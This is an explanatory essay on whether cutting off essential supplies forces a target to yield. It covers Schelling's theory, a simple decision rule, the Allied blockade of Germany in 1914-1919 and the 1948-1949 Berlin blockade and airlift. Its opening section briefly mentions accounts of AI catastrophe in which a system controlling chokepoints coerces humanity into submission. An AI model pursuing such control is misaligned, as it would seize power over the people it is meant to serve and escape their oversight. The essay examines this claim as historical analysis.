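# Blockades, embargoes and sanctions as tests of whether controlling chokepoints compels submission

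## What it takes for a cut-off to compel

Governments have long tested whether cutting off an essential supply can make others obey. The earliest case recorded in *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) dates from 432 BCE, when Athens restricted trade with the city of Megara before the Peloponnesian War. Scholars still disagree about whether the method works, and *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts* (Jentleson, 2000) found that some studies count as successes the same cases that others count as failures. The question also comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, because some accounts of AI catastrophe hold that a system controlling a few essential supplies could make humanity submit. The closest evidence is the record of states' many attempts to coerce each other this way.

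A chokepoint is a route, supply or service that many depend on and one party can close, such as a strait, a gas pipeline or a payments network. The party that controls it is the holder, and the party the holder wants to influence is the target. A cut-off is any use of a chokepoint to withhold supplies. It can be a blockade, which uses force to stop goods from reaching or leaving a place; an embargo, which is a refusal to sell to the target or trade with it; or sanctions, which are legal limits on trade, finance or travel that aim to change the target's conduct. Writers define these terms differently. Iacoviello uses "embargo" only for a complete ban on trade with a country, while Jentleson's definition of sanctions also includes measures that aim only to limit a target's military strength.

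### Hurting, taking and compelling

In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of force that can look the same from outside. Brute force takes or destroys something without the target's consent. Coercion gets the target to choose what the coercer wants, by threatening or inflicting harm that the target can avoid by complying. Brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because people give way to avoid harm still to come. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a fighter can disable a man with a blow, but to make him walk to jail, the fighter applies a painful hold that eases as long as he walks.

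A cut-off can harm a target, make it obey, or make its consent unnecessary, as when a garrison starves and the attackers walk in. A target can suffer great harm without obeying, yet people who argue about cut-offs often offer evidence of harm as though it were evidence of obedience. Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) reports that two million Biafrans starved when Nigeria blockaded their breakaway region in the late 1960s. Biafra fought on until 200,000 Nigerian troops overran its last strongholds.

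Deterrence uses a threat to keep a target from starting something, while compellence is coercion that demands a change in what the target is doing. Compellence requires more of the state making the threat, for reasons Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, using blockade as an example. A deterring state can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, but a compelling state usually has to start the harm and keep it up until the target acts. It has to set a deadline, since a target can ignore a demand that never falls due, and it has to say how much is enough, because "go back", unlike "stop", leaves open how far. Its promise to stop the harm is also harder to believe, because it is asking for trust during an attack, whereas a deterring state that has not fired has been keeping its promise all along. Weiss (2025), in *How Coercive Diplomacy Works*, puts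 the historical success rate of compellence at 35 percent.

A blockade avoids some of the problems of using direct force. Schelling compared it to a landlord who gets a tenant out by turning off the water and electricity rather than by force. Nobody dies on the first day, no single act provokes a violent reply, and the target can end the suffering by complying. In Schelling's example of success, from June 1945, French forces under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until it withdrew. The French depended entirely on American supplies, so they withdrew.

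Within coercion, Pape also distinguished between punishing a population and denying a government the means to fight. Punishment makes holding out more painful, through hunger, cold or bombing, until the prize no longer seems worth it. Denial wrecks the strategy by which the government hopes to win or keep the prize, so that further suffering would achieve nothing. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) analysed more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that the key to success was to attack the enemy's military strategy, not its economy, people or leaders. Applying this finding to blockades requires some care because it comes from air campaigns. A cut-off can also punish and deny at once. The blockade of Biafra starved civilians and reduced the region's ability to import weapons or pay for them. Pape credits it with helping Nigeria win the war, but not with coercing Biafra.

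### A rule for when the target yields

A simple decision rule combines these ideas. Suppose the target would lose L each month under a complete cut-off, in whatever unit it uses to weigh its losses. It will offset a share of that loss, s, through leakage (supplies that arrive despite the cut-off) and substitution (switching to another good, source or method, or doing without). If the target expects the cut-off to last T months, it will expect to lose L × (1 − s) × T by holding out.

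Yielding costs the target its stake, V, which is the value to it of what the holder wants it to give up. But yielding may not end the harm. Let a be the probability that it does. A target that yields then pays V for certain, and still runs a risk of 1 − a of suffering the whole cut-off anyway. Comparing the two courses, the target does better to yield when

a × L × (1 − s) × T > V

Suppose a target would lose 10 a month under a complete cut-off, can offset 60 percent of the loss, expects the cut-off to last a year, and sees a 50 percent chance that yielding would bring relief. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 × 12, or 24. If the stake is worth 30, the target holds out. If the holder then stops every leak and removes every substitute, s falls to zero, the left side rises to 60, and the target yields. But if the stake were 200, as it might be if the demand were for a government to give up power,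 the target would hold out even under a total cut-off. It would have to expect more than 40 months of complete deprivation before yielding made sense.

The terms on the left multiply, so a low value for one can cancel out high values for the rest. This is clearest with a, which is zero if the target is sure that the harm will continue whatever it does. No amount of suffering will then make it comply. Iacoviello observes that few people expect the restrictions on China's access to advanced chip-making technology to end, whatever China changes in its policies. Such measures may well slow a rival down, but they give it no reason to comply and a strong reason to develop its own supply.

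Assurance, the target's reason to believe that yielding will end the harm and bring no further demands, raises *a*. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person also hears a promise not to shoot if he stops. Powerful states find that promise hard to make. Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, a 2025 book on threats against nuclear programmes, cites counts in which American threats succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time. It attributes much of the failure to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. South Africa's leaders, for instance, saw little point in yielding over nuclear weapons in the 1980s because they expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway.

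Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro found some experimental support for this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). They gave a nationally representative sample of Americans a hypothetical dispute with China, and varied China's power and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, while a record of restraint made its assurances more credible. The study surveyed the public rather than leaders in a crisis, so the size of the effect on real governments is unknown. Its direction still matters for the rule, because a stronger holder's show of strength may raise L and T but also lower a.

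Denial lowers the right side of the inequality, because a stake is worth its full value only if holding out will keep it. A government that values a province at 200 but gives itself a one-in-four chance of keeping it is defending something worth 50. The total cut-off that failed earlier, at 60, is now enough. This may partly explain why Pape found attacks on military strategy so much more effective than attacks on civilians.

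How long the holder can keep up a cut-off is limited by blowback, the harm it does to the holder itself, such as lost sales, the expense of patrols or quarrels with allies. Schelling noted that the party applying the pressure must be able to tolerate it for as long as it takes to work. Suppose blowback is 10 a month and the concession is worth 40 to the holder. The holder then has no good reason to plan for more than four months. A target that knows this will set T at 4 instead of 12, and even a cut-off without leaks will bring the left side only to 20, short of the original stake of 30. According to Iacoviello, small economies that impose sanctions alone often fail because they do limited damage to the target and disproportionate damage to themselves.

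The rule is crude and leaves out pride, error and the gap between those who suffer and those who decide. Pride can raise the stake after the cut-off begins, because giving way to a foreigner becomes a loss in itself. Pape argues that nationalism makes even weak and disorganised states willing to endure considerable punishment. Error affects both sides. Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares the coercing state to a poker player who can see only one hand. The coercing state doesn't know how much the target will bear, so it may demand too much. The target may just as easily misjudge how long the coercing state will last.

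The rule's most serious omission is probably that it treats the target as a single person, when the people who suffer may not be the people who decide. Pape notes that governments under sanctions can often shift the burden onto their opponents or onto people without a vote. The loss that affects the decision may then be a small fraction of the country's total loss. Schelling made a similar point about the bombing of London in 1940. Londoners had reason to flee the bombs, but Churchill's government experienced them as disrupted transport and late workers, and fear of a few casualties was not going to change its policy. Since the 1990s, sanctioning governments have tried to put pressure on decision-makers directly by freezing the assets of officials and their associates and barring them from travel. Such targeting is imperfect. Iacoviello cites research finding that the 2014 American sanctions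 against Russian companies tightened credit inside Russia so much that firms not under sanctions shrank more than those that were.

### Judging whether a cut-off worked

Judging whether a cut-off compelled its target requires knowing what the holder demanded, what the target conceded, and whether the cut-off caused the concession. Pape uses a version of this test and accepts only 5 of 115 cases as successes for sanctions. The target must have conceded a significant part of the demand after the holder threatened or imposed sanctions, and there must be no more credible explanation for the change. Conquest counts as a failure of coercion, because a government that gives in only after military defeat was not persuaded by earlier pressure. Where a holder used both economic pressure and military threats, Pape looks at the timing. He attributes a concession to the ultimatum if it came years after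 the sanctions but days after the ultimatum, unless the leaders who conceded gave a different reason at the time.

Whether Rhodesia counts as a success for sanctions depends on what caused its white-minority government to give in. Sanctions began in 1965 and white rule ended in 1979, so the sanctioning states got what they had demanded. But in Pape's account, the sanctions had little effect on the economy for ten years, and the government sought terms only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. Jentleson also warns against the opposite mistake. A policy can fail even though the sanctions had their intended effect, and sanctions can fail because of how a government ran them. Neither case proves that better-designed sanctions would have failed too.

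David Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999), rejects compliance as the sole measure of success. He would also count what the sanctions cost each side, how much each had at stake, and what the alternatives were. On Rhodesia, he finds it remarkable that so fundamental a change came so quickly, and he argues that any contribution from sanctions deserves extra weight because the demand was so hard to meet. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which an enemy buys a bullet and the intended victim buys a bulletproof vest. If the vest was expensive, the enemy spent the money well, even though nobody died. This is sound advice for a government choosing among policies, but it does not show whether sanctions compel submission, because the person in the vest has not done what the enemy wanted. Costs to either side should therefore be assessed separately from compliance.

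The record of imposed cut-offs also suffers from a selection effect, because some targets give in after a holder threatens a cut-off and before it imposes one. Jentleson points out that these cases are harder to find and that leaving them out can bias the results. The targets most likely to yield may already have done so, and those that remain tend to have high stakes, good substitutes or little faith in the holder's word. For example, a list of long blockades could easily miss the Aosta Valley case, in which a message was enough to make de Gaulle yield.

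## The Allied blockade of Germany, 1914 to 1919

From August 1914 to July 1919, Britain, France and their allies blockaded Germany, and several hundred thousand German civilians died of hunger and the diseases that came with it. Many historians have held that hunger made Germany give up the war. If they are right, this is the clearest case in which cutting off supplies forced a great power to submit. Two related cases from the same war are Germany's attempt to starve Britain with submarines and the Allies' continued blockade after the armistice of November 1918, when Germany could no longer fight and the Allies were pressing it to sign a peace treaty.

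### How the Allies closed the sea

The great powers had accepted rules since 1856 that required a blockading navy to station its ships just off the enemy's ports. By 1914, mines, torpedoes, submarines and coastal guns would have sunk any fleet that tried. According to Kramer's *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (2020), the British Admiralty had therefore decided in 1913 to intercept ships far from Germany. Ships from the Atlantic could reach Germany only through the English Channel or around the north of Scotland. A patrol at Dover controlled the Channel, and a squadron that grew from eight ships to forty watched the northern route. Germany's own merchant fleet stopped sailing the oceans within a week. Of its 1,500 ships, the Allies captured 245, while 1,059 sat in neutral ports and 221 stayed in the Baltic.

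The Royal Navy sent the neutral ships it intercepted to a harbour such as Kirkwall, in Orkney, where customs officers recorded the cargo, its owner and its destination and telegraphed the details to a committee in London. The committee could release the ship, have part of the cargo unloaded, or send everything to a prize court, which ruled on whether Britain could keep it. Informants and consular staff abroad supplied copies of ships' manifests and reports on merchants, banks and insurers, so the committee often knew more about a cargo than was in the ship's papers. From 1915 a minefield made it dangerous to sail on without stopping. *Starving Them Out* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018) cites the historian Eric Osborne's count of about 15,000 ships that stopped for a search between 1914 and 1917 and fewer than 700 that slipped through.

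At first the Allies did not try to keep food from German civilians. They worked from the London Declaration of 1909, an agreement that no state had ratified. It allowed a navy to seize arms bound for the enemy, but it allowed the seizure of food and fuel only if they were meant for the enemy's armed forces. Ores, cotton and fertiliser could not be seized at all. The Allies lengthened the list of forbidden goods during the first months of the war. In February 1915, Germany announced that its submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. Britain replied on 11 March with an order to stop all goods entering or leaving Germany, including food.

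Even under this order, Germany could still trade on a large scale through its neutral neighbours. New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million in the year before the war to $5.8 million in the war's first year, but its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. The neutrals also sold Germany their own produce and replaced it with imported food. In the first half of 1916, Dutch food worth 5 million gold marks reached Germany every day. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting of politicians that Germany would have lost the war early that year without the neutrals' supplies.

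To keep goods from reaching Germany through neutral countries, the Allies rationed Dutch, Danish and Swedish imports of essential goods to pre-war quantities, made shipping companies promise not to pass cargoes on, and bought up surplus produce. British consuls gave approved cargoes a certificate, called a navicert, that let them through without delay. The British had to move slowly, since harsher treatment might have driven Sweden or the Netherlands into the war on Germany's side, or turned the United States against Britain. They did not persuade the Dutch to limit food sales to Germany until the autumn of 1916.

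When the United States entered the war in April 1917, the neutrals lost their strongest defender and faced another blockader. According to Broadberry and Vonyó's *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1* (2025), American exports to the Netherlands fell from $97.5 million in the year to June 1916 to $6.4 million in the year to June 1918. Over the same period, exports to Denmark fell from $55.9 million to $5 million, and exports to Sweden from $52 million to $4.1 million. Dutch food exports to Germany dwindled to nothing in 1918. By then, Germany's total imports were 61 percent below their 1913 level after adjusting for inflation, but it had taken the Allies about three years to achieve this.

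### Why Germans went hungry

In December 1914, a commission of German experts reported that before the war the country had imported about 20 percent of its calories and 42 percent of its fats, and that it could hold out for many years if people changed what they ate. These averages hid Germany's dependence on imported fodder and saltpetre. Its livestock ate about 6 million tons of imported fodder a year, and all of its saltpetre, a source of nitrogen for fertiliser and explosives, came by sea from Chile.

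German chemists solved much of the nitrogen problem. Shortly before the war, Fritz Haber had found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and Carl Bosch had adapted it for industrial production at the chemical company BASF. With a state guarantee of high profits, BASF raised output from the equivalent of 6,000 tons of nitrogen a year to 200,000. By the end of 1915, according to Kramer, this and another new process supplied 90 percent of the nitrogen that Germany needed for explosives and 70 percent of what its farms needed. Farmers still ran short later, because munitions factories had priority for nitrates.

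The government managed food much less well. It set maximum prices, so farmers switched to products without a price limit or sold in secret. On the commission's advice, it had 9 million pigs slaughtered by April 1915 because they ate grain that people could eat. It considered the loss of their manure only afterwards. It rationed grain from early 1915, and later much else, through many agencies, including a War Corporation for Sauerkraut. After the potato crop failed, people in the cities lived largely on swedes in the winter of 1916 to 1917. The official ration fell to 1,344 calories a day in autumn 1916 and to 1,100 by summer 1917, too little to live on, so people turned to the black market. Howard reports in *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany* that by the end of the war between a third and a half of all meat, eggs and fruit was sold there, at up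 to ten times pre-war prices.

The army ate first. Howard gives figures for average daily meat consumption, in grams per person:

| Group | 1914 | 1916 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 285 | 160 | 127 |
| Farm households feeding themselves | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Other civilians | 145 | 65 | 28 |

German farm families ate more meat in 1918 than in 1914, while other civilians ate four-fifths less. Kramer finds that combat troops never suffered serious nutritional deficiencies, but about two-thirds of civilians did not have enough food from 1915 onward.

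Broadberry and Vonyó attribute 17.5 to 27.6 percent of Germany's food shortage to the blockade and the rest to the collapse of German farming. Before the war, Germany grew 80 percent of its food and imported 20 percent. Farm output fell by 40 percent between 1913 and 1918, which removed 32 percent of the pre-war food supply (0.8 × 40). Imports fell by 61 percent, which removed another 12.2 percent (0.2 × 61). The higher estimate is the share of the total loss that came from imports, or 12.2 of 44.2 points. Two-thirds of the men who worked on farms had joined the army, which also took the horses. Farmers also had less reason to grow food for sale because there was little left in the shops for them to buy.

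This calculation is rough. It understates the blockade's effect by treating harvests lost for want of Chilean nitrate, and meat lost for want of foreign fodder, as failures of German farming, although the blockade helped to cause both. It overstates the effect by attributing every lost import to the blockade, when Germany had gone to war with several of its main suppliers. Russia alone had provided a fifth of Germany's imported wheat and almost half of its imported bran, and would have stopped selling even without a blockade. Germany also struggled to pay for imports, since more than half of its pre-war exports had gone to countries that were now its enemies. Still, the errors would have to be large for the blockade to be the main cause of the food shortages. Between 1916 and 1917, monthly imports of wheat and rye fell by about 17,000 tons, while Germany's own production fell by 282,000.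 Russia, a major food exporter before the war, had severe shortages in its cities by 1916 for some of the same reasons, including conscription and the loss of farm horses.

### Counting the dead

The best-known estimate of the deaths comes from the Reich Health Office, Germany's public health authority. In December 1918, just after the armistice, it attributed 762,796 civilian deaths to the blockade. The office counted all wartime civilian deaths above the 1913 level as caused by the blockade. Bernhard Menne, a German editor in exile, later argued that the figure was meant to counter Allied claims for reparations. In 1928 F. Bumm, the office's president in 1918, published a figure of 424,000, which included deaths from lack of heating.

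Later writers have mostly chosen between such figures. Kramer gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000. The lower number comes from the historian Jay Winter, and the higher one appears in several histories, two of which took it from German sources from just after the war. *The blockade in the first World War* (Cox, 2024) uses the two German figures as its range, or 0.5 to 1 percent of the population. Tooze, in *The economic weapon*, reports that the historian Nicholas Mulder gives a still lower estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 for Germany and its allies together.

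Howard recounted civilian deaths from German records and found 474,085 more from 1914 to 1919 than there would have been at the 1913 level. His total is lower than the Health Office's partly because he left out the territories that Germany lost after the war. But any simple comparison with 1913 is likely to miss some deaths, because millions of men had left the civilian population for the army and births had halved, from 1.84 million in 1913 to 0.93 million in 1918. About 15 percent of German infants died in their first year, so the fall in births alone would have meant some 130,000 fewer infant deaths in 1918. That decrease could hide an equal number of extra deaths among older people.

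Influenza distorts the count in the other direction. More than half of the excess deaths in Howard's count fell in 1918, the year of the pandemic, and estimates of how many Germans influenza killed range from about 10,000 to 209,000. Howard favours a low figure, but death rates among women, which exclude soldiers killed in battle, suggest a higher one. In England, which had enough food, the rate rose from 11.4 per thousand in 1917 to 14.6 in 1918. In Germany it rose only slightly more, from 17.6 to 21.6, so influenza probably explains much of that year's peak.

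The figures for 1917 are better evidence of hunger because they predate the pandemic. The death rate among German women that year was 23 percent higher than in 1913, which meant roughly 100,000 extra deaths, while the English rate had fallen. These figures make it hard to accept Niall Ferguson's description of the official total as "fantastic" in *The Pity of War* (1998), if he meant that few people died. Cox's analysis of German children's heights and weights in *Hunger games* also shows that they were deprived of nutrition during the blockade years.

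None of these methods separates deaths due to the blockade from deaths due to German policy. The blockade accounted for a quarter of the lost food, but that does not mean it caused a quarter of the deaths, because a modest cut in diet that people could otherwise survive can kill them if they are already hungry.

### Germany's attempt to starve Britain

Britain looked much easier to starve than Germany because it grew only 35 percent of its calories and imported most of the rest by sea. Germany's first submarine campaign, in 1915, used too few boats to do serious damage, and the Kaiser restricted it after a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them American.

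In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, asked to resume the submarine campaign, this time sinking neutral ships as well. He calculated that submarines could destroy 600,000 tons of shipping a month and that fear would keep two-fifths of neutral ships away. He expected traffic to Britain to fall by 39 percent after five months, and hunger and riots to then force the British to ask for peace. Bethmann Hollweg had resisted this throughout 1916 because he expected it to bring the United States into the war, but the navy prevailed in January 1917.

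Holtzendorff was right about the sinkings, which averaged about 630,000 tons a month from February to May. In April the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral John Jellicoe, warned the war cabinet that disaster was certain. Yet the British diet barely shrank. Broadberry and Vonyó put the daily food consumption of a standard working man, who needed 3,300 calories, at 3,442 calories before the war and 3,320 in 1917, the worst year.

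The British had found many ways to get by with fewer ships and to lose fewer. Merchant ships began to sail in convoys, which were as hard for a submarine to find as a single ship and had warship escorts. Submarines sank 102 ships in 16,693 convoy sailings. The government also bought more from North America, a shorter voyage away, whose share of British imports rose from 25 percent in 1914 to 49 percent in 1918. It cut inessential imports, so total imports fell by 7 million tons between 1916 and 1917 without a food crisis. It guaranteed grain prices to farmers and had them plough up pasture, since land yields more calories when planted with wheat or potatoes than when grazed by cattle. The wheat harvest of 1918 was more than 50 percent larger than that of 1913. By May 1918 the Allies, above all the Americans, were building ships faster than they were losing them.

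The campaign also backfired, as Bethmann Hollweg had feared it would. The United States joined the war in April 1917, brought the Allies credit, grain and shipyards, and helped close the neutral routes on which Germany relied.

### Whether hunger won the war

Archibald Bell, who wrote the British official history of the blockade, argued that it brought about the German revolution and the fall of the Kaiser. The British government kept his book from the public until 1961, and Cundy (2015) suggests in *A "Weapon of Starvation"* that the scale of the civilian deaths may have been the reason. Osborne calls the blockade Britain's main contribution to the Allied victory. Some German testimony supports Bell and Osborne. In October 1918 the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann told the war cabinet that the country had no meat or fats left, and that it could not deliver potatoes because it was 4,000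 railway wagons short each day. General Erich Ludendorff, who was directing the German war effort, blamed the army's defeat in August 1918 partly on the potato shortage at home. Howard estimates that 750,000 soldiers deserted before the armistice, many of them plundering food as they went.

But the timing of Germany's surrender fits poorly with the idea that the blockade compelled it. Food was scarcest in the winter of 1916 to 1917, and Germany's leaders responded by escalating the war at sea. Germany did propose peace that winter, but it did not offer to accept Allied terms. It asked for an armistice only in October 1918, after more than four years of war and three and a half years of a blockade that covered food. By then the blockade was almost complete, yet Germans were getting more calories than in 1917, though less fat and protein. The military position, however, had changed. Ludendorff's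 spring offensive had failed, and the Allies were driving his army back. On 29 September the high command accepted that the war was lost and told the civilian government to seek an armistice.

Kramer concludes that the Allies won on the battlefield and that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision. Some of the testimony on both sides is self-serving. Ludendorff wanted to blame the home front for his own defeat. Albrecht Philipp, a nationalist politician whom Kramer quotes, told a parliamentary inquiry in 1927 that the food situation had not been bad enough to justify giving up, but his party had a motive to deny the politicians of 1918 an excuse. Regardless of what either man said, the sequence of events favours Kramer's conclusion. Germany gave in only after military defeat, so by Pape's test the wartime blockade failed to coerce it.

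The blockade probably helped to defeat the German army. Germany had imported 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States. In October 1918 Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, an army group commander, reported that his lorries lacked fuel and that aircraft would be grounded within two months if Romanian supplies stopped. Kramer judges that shortages of oil and industrial materials affected the military balance more than shortages of food. This was denial, in Pape's sense, and it worked because Allied armies were there to exploit the shortages. Broadberry and Harrison, introducing *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688* (2025), likewise find that economic warfare more generally worked best alongside fighting power and was ineffective without it.

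The decision rule in the previous section helps to explain why Germany complied so little before 1918 despite so much suffering. Most of the hungry were civilians in the towns, while the generals commanded an army that was still fed and, until the summer of 1918, still hoped to win. Small concessions would not have ended the hunger either, because David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister from December 1916, rejected a negotiated peace and wanted to fight on "to a knockout".

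### From the armistice to the peace treaty

The armistice of 11 November 1918 left the blockade in place, and the Allies promised only to "contemplate" supplying whatever food they found necessary. They also extended the blockade to the Baltic, which kept German fishing boats in port. Germany no longer had any prospect of winning the war. Its soldiers were going home without waiting for orders, and by 21 January General Wilhelm Groener, Ludendorff's successor, reported that the army in the west had "vanished".

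British officials were frank about using food to put pressure on Germany. In January 1919 the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, argued that the blockade would speed the signing of a peace treaty and help direct food to the parts of Germany resisting Bolshevism. A report for the War Office in February called the threat of starvation "a powerful lever for negotiation".

The blockade made Germany give in to at least one Allied demand, which was for its merchant fleet. The Germans agreed to hand it over within weeks, provided that German crews stayed aboard and the ships carried food to Germany, but sailors' unions in Hamburg held up the transfer. The Allies also quarrelled over payment, because France wanted to keep Germany's gold for reparations. Under an agreement reached at Brussels in mid-March, Germany surrendered the ships and a large sum in gold and foreign currency in return for the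 right to buy up to 370,000 tons of food a month. Howard finds that no food arrived before then. The demand was specific and the concession followed from it, so this is fairly good evidence of coercion.

The Allies also demanded that Germany dissolve the workers' and soldiers' councils formed during the revolution. The new government moved against them, and Scheidemann, by then one of its leaders, said it had to stay on good terms with the Allies to get food. But this is weaker evidence that the blockade compelled submission, because the government saw the councils as rivals and wanted to be rid of them anyway.

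Howard blames the prolonged blockade for about 245,000 civilian deaths after the armistice, which is probably too many. About 40 percent of them occurred in November 1918, at the height of the influenza pandemic, when the decision to continue the blockade could not yet have had much effect. His own table shows 71,449 excess deaths for the whole of 1919. Germans also kept food from each other. The army held 1.5 million tons at the end of the war, and American troops advancing to the Rhine found country people well fed while city families went hungry. Howard estimates that the soldiers' councils seized and distributed about a million tons from army stores and large farms, which may have done more to prevent famine that winter than anything the Allies did.

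The Allies eased the blockade in March 1919 partly because they feared its effects on themselves. Lloyd George warned that memories of starvation would cause hatred and drive Germans towards revolution. The commander of the British army on the Rhine urged the immediate delivery of food as deaths mounted among women, children and the sick. Relief then came slowly because Germany could not pay for all it needed. The Allies had promised 2.2 million tons by the end of September, but only 622,000 had arrived by harvest time.

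Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919, and the Allies lifted the blockade on 12 July. Cundy holds that they had prolonged it to compel Germany to accept the treaty, and Osborne calls it a "weapon for peace". It was clear that signing would end the blockade and refusing would bring it back in full. But by the time Germany signed, the Allies had been letting food in for three months, and some 346,000 tons of grain, flour and fodder had arrived. Allied troops were also occupying the Rhineland, and refusing to sign risked a renewed war that Germany had no army to fight. The blockade made refusal more painful, but defeat had already taken away most of what Germany could gain by refusing.

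## The Soviet blockade of Berlin and the airlift, 1948 to 1949

Unlike the Allied blockade of Germany, whose effects are hard to separate from those of defeat in battle, the Soviet blockade of Berlin involved no fighting. From June 1948 to May 1949, the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals between western Germany and the western half of Berlin, but did not get what it wanted. The usual explanation is that American and British aircraft kept the city supplied. More recent histories add that a good deal of food and fuel arrived by land from the Soviet zone.

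### What the Soviet Union wanted and what it closed

After 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a zone of Germany and a sector of Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside the Soviet zone. By 1948 the three Western powers were preparing to turn their zones into a West German state. On 20 June they introduced a new currency, the Deutsche Mark, in their zones and a few days later extended it to their sectors of Berlin.

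Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, mainly wanted to remove the new currency from Berlin, stop the plan for a West German state, or force the Western powers out of the city. Miller (1998) argues in *To Save a City*, a US Air Force history, that Stalin wanted to reverse the Western decisions on Germany, and that expelling the garrisons was a longer-term goal. The University of Birmingham's *Cold War History* calls the blockade a direct attempt to make the Western powers abandon their sectors. It says the Soviets reasoned that if the Americans wanted a separate West German state, they would have to give up their enclave in the east.

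Stalin's statements about his aims conflict. In March 1948 he told Wilhelm Pieck, a German communist leader, that "perhaps we can kick them out". In August he assured the Western ambassadors that he had no such intention, which an encyclopedia entry, *Berlin Blockade*, dismisses as disinformation. Müller-Toovey, Hansen and colleagues note in *Blockaded Victors*, a collection of essays from three Berlin museums, that the Moscow archives that might settle the matter are closed. Stalin's aims affect how much the Western powers would have had to concede. Changing the banknotes in half a city would have been a small concession, but dropping the West German state would have meant giving up much of their policy for Europe.

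The Soviet authorities closed the land and water routes in stages between 19 and 29 June. Guards first stopped passenger trains and motorway traffic, then all rail and barge freight, citing "technical difficulties". The authorities also cut off the electricity that the western sectors drew from the east, and announced that they would stop supplying those sectors with food. The Western powers had little legal ground for protest, because they had never obtained a written right to use the roads and railways. They did have a written right to fly in, because in November 1945 the four powers had approved three air corridors to prevent collisions. Each was 20 miles wide, and they linked Berlin with Hamburg, Bückeburg and Frankfurt. The Soviet Union left these corridors open.

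About two million Berliners lived in the western sectors, along with some 22,700 occupation personnel. At the end of the war the city could produce only 2 percent of the food it needed. According to Miller, its stocks on 30 June would last 18 days for potatoes, 19 for meat and milk, 25 for flour, 54 for cereal, 56 for fat and 81 for sugar. The American military government set the basic food ration at a little over 1,500 tons a day, or roughly 700 grams per person. (These are American tons, of 907 kilograms.) Officials first hoped that 3,475 tons a day would cover food, coal and other necessities, but the working minimum became 4,500 and rose to 5,000 in the autumn.

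President Truman's advisers favoured withdrawal because they did not believe anyone could supply a city of that size during a blockade. Truman answered, "We are staying. Period." General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy up the motorway. Brian Robertson, his British counterpart, told him this would mean war and suggested supplying the city by air. Clay began the airlift without asking Washington and expected it to last a few weeks at most. Soviet officials in Germany were already celebrating. They knew the German air force had failed to supply its own army at Stalingrad, and they expected an airlift to Berlin to collapse by winter.

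### How the airlift grew

The timeline in the AlliiertenMuseum's *The Berlin Airlift 1948/49*, together with Miller's figures, shows how far the Soviet calculation was out:

| Date | Tons delivered that day |
|---|---|
| 28 June 1948 | 268 |
| 31 July 1948 | 3,157 |
| 12 August 1948 | 4,724 |
| 26 February 1949 | more than 8,000 |
| 16 April 1949 | 12,941 |

In its first five weeks, to the end of July, the airlift delivered 69,000 tons, less than half of what the 4,500-ton daily minimum required, so the city was also using up its stocks. The airlift first passed the daily minimum on 12 August. By the time it ended in the autumn of 1949, it had brought in about 2.3 million tons, 68 percent of it coal and 23 percent food. At least 78 people died in accidents.

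The first big improvement was the switch to larger aircraft. The Americans began with about a hundred C-47s, twin-engined transports worn out by the war, which carried some three tons each. The four-engined C-54 carried ten. On 31 July, 122 flights by C-54s delivered 1,072 tons, while 200 flights by C-47s delivered 647. Berlin's few runways limited the number of landings, so the load on each aircraft was important. The US Air Force brought in C-54s from as far away as Alaska and Hawaii, and withdrew its last C-47 from the airlift at the end of September. The British used a more mixed fleet, including 104 aircraft from 25 private companies, some of which had tankers for liquid fuel.

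The airlift also needed more runways in Berlin, which at first had only two main airfields, Tempelhof in the American sector and Gatow in the British. The Americans built new runways at Tempelhof, and 19,000 workers built a third airfield at Tegel, in the French sector, in about three months. The first aircraft landed there on 5 November. The Americans also began flying from bases in the British zone, which were closer to Berlin than their own.

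Major General William Tunner, who had run the wartime airlift over the Himalayas to China, took command of the American operation at the end of July. On 13 August, in low cloud and heavy rain, one C-54 crashed at the end of a runway in Berlin, another burst its tyres trying to avoid it, and the aircraft behind them circled overhead in a dangerous stack. Tunner then banned stacking, and any pilot who missed the approach had to fly back to base with the cargo and rejoin the queue.

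Miller's *Global Supply and Maintenance for the Berlin Airlift, 1948-1949* compares the airlift system to a conveyor belt. The C-54s flew in along the southern corridor at three-minute intervals, all at the same speed, and returned through the central one. That interval allowed 480 landings a day at one airfield and 1,440 at three. In October 1948 Tunner took command of the combined British and American operations. The C-54s flew a year's normal hours in a few weeks, and the Americans were so short of mechanics that they hired Germans who had serviced the Luftwaffe's aircraft, and translated the manuals for them. Better maintenance helped raise the airlift's average to more than 190,000 tons a month from April to July 1949, about 60,000 more than in the previous four months, with almost the same number of American aircraft.

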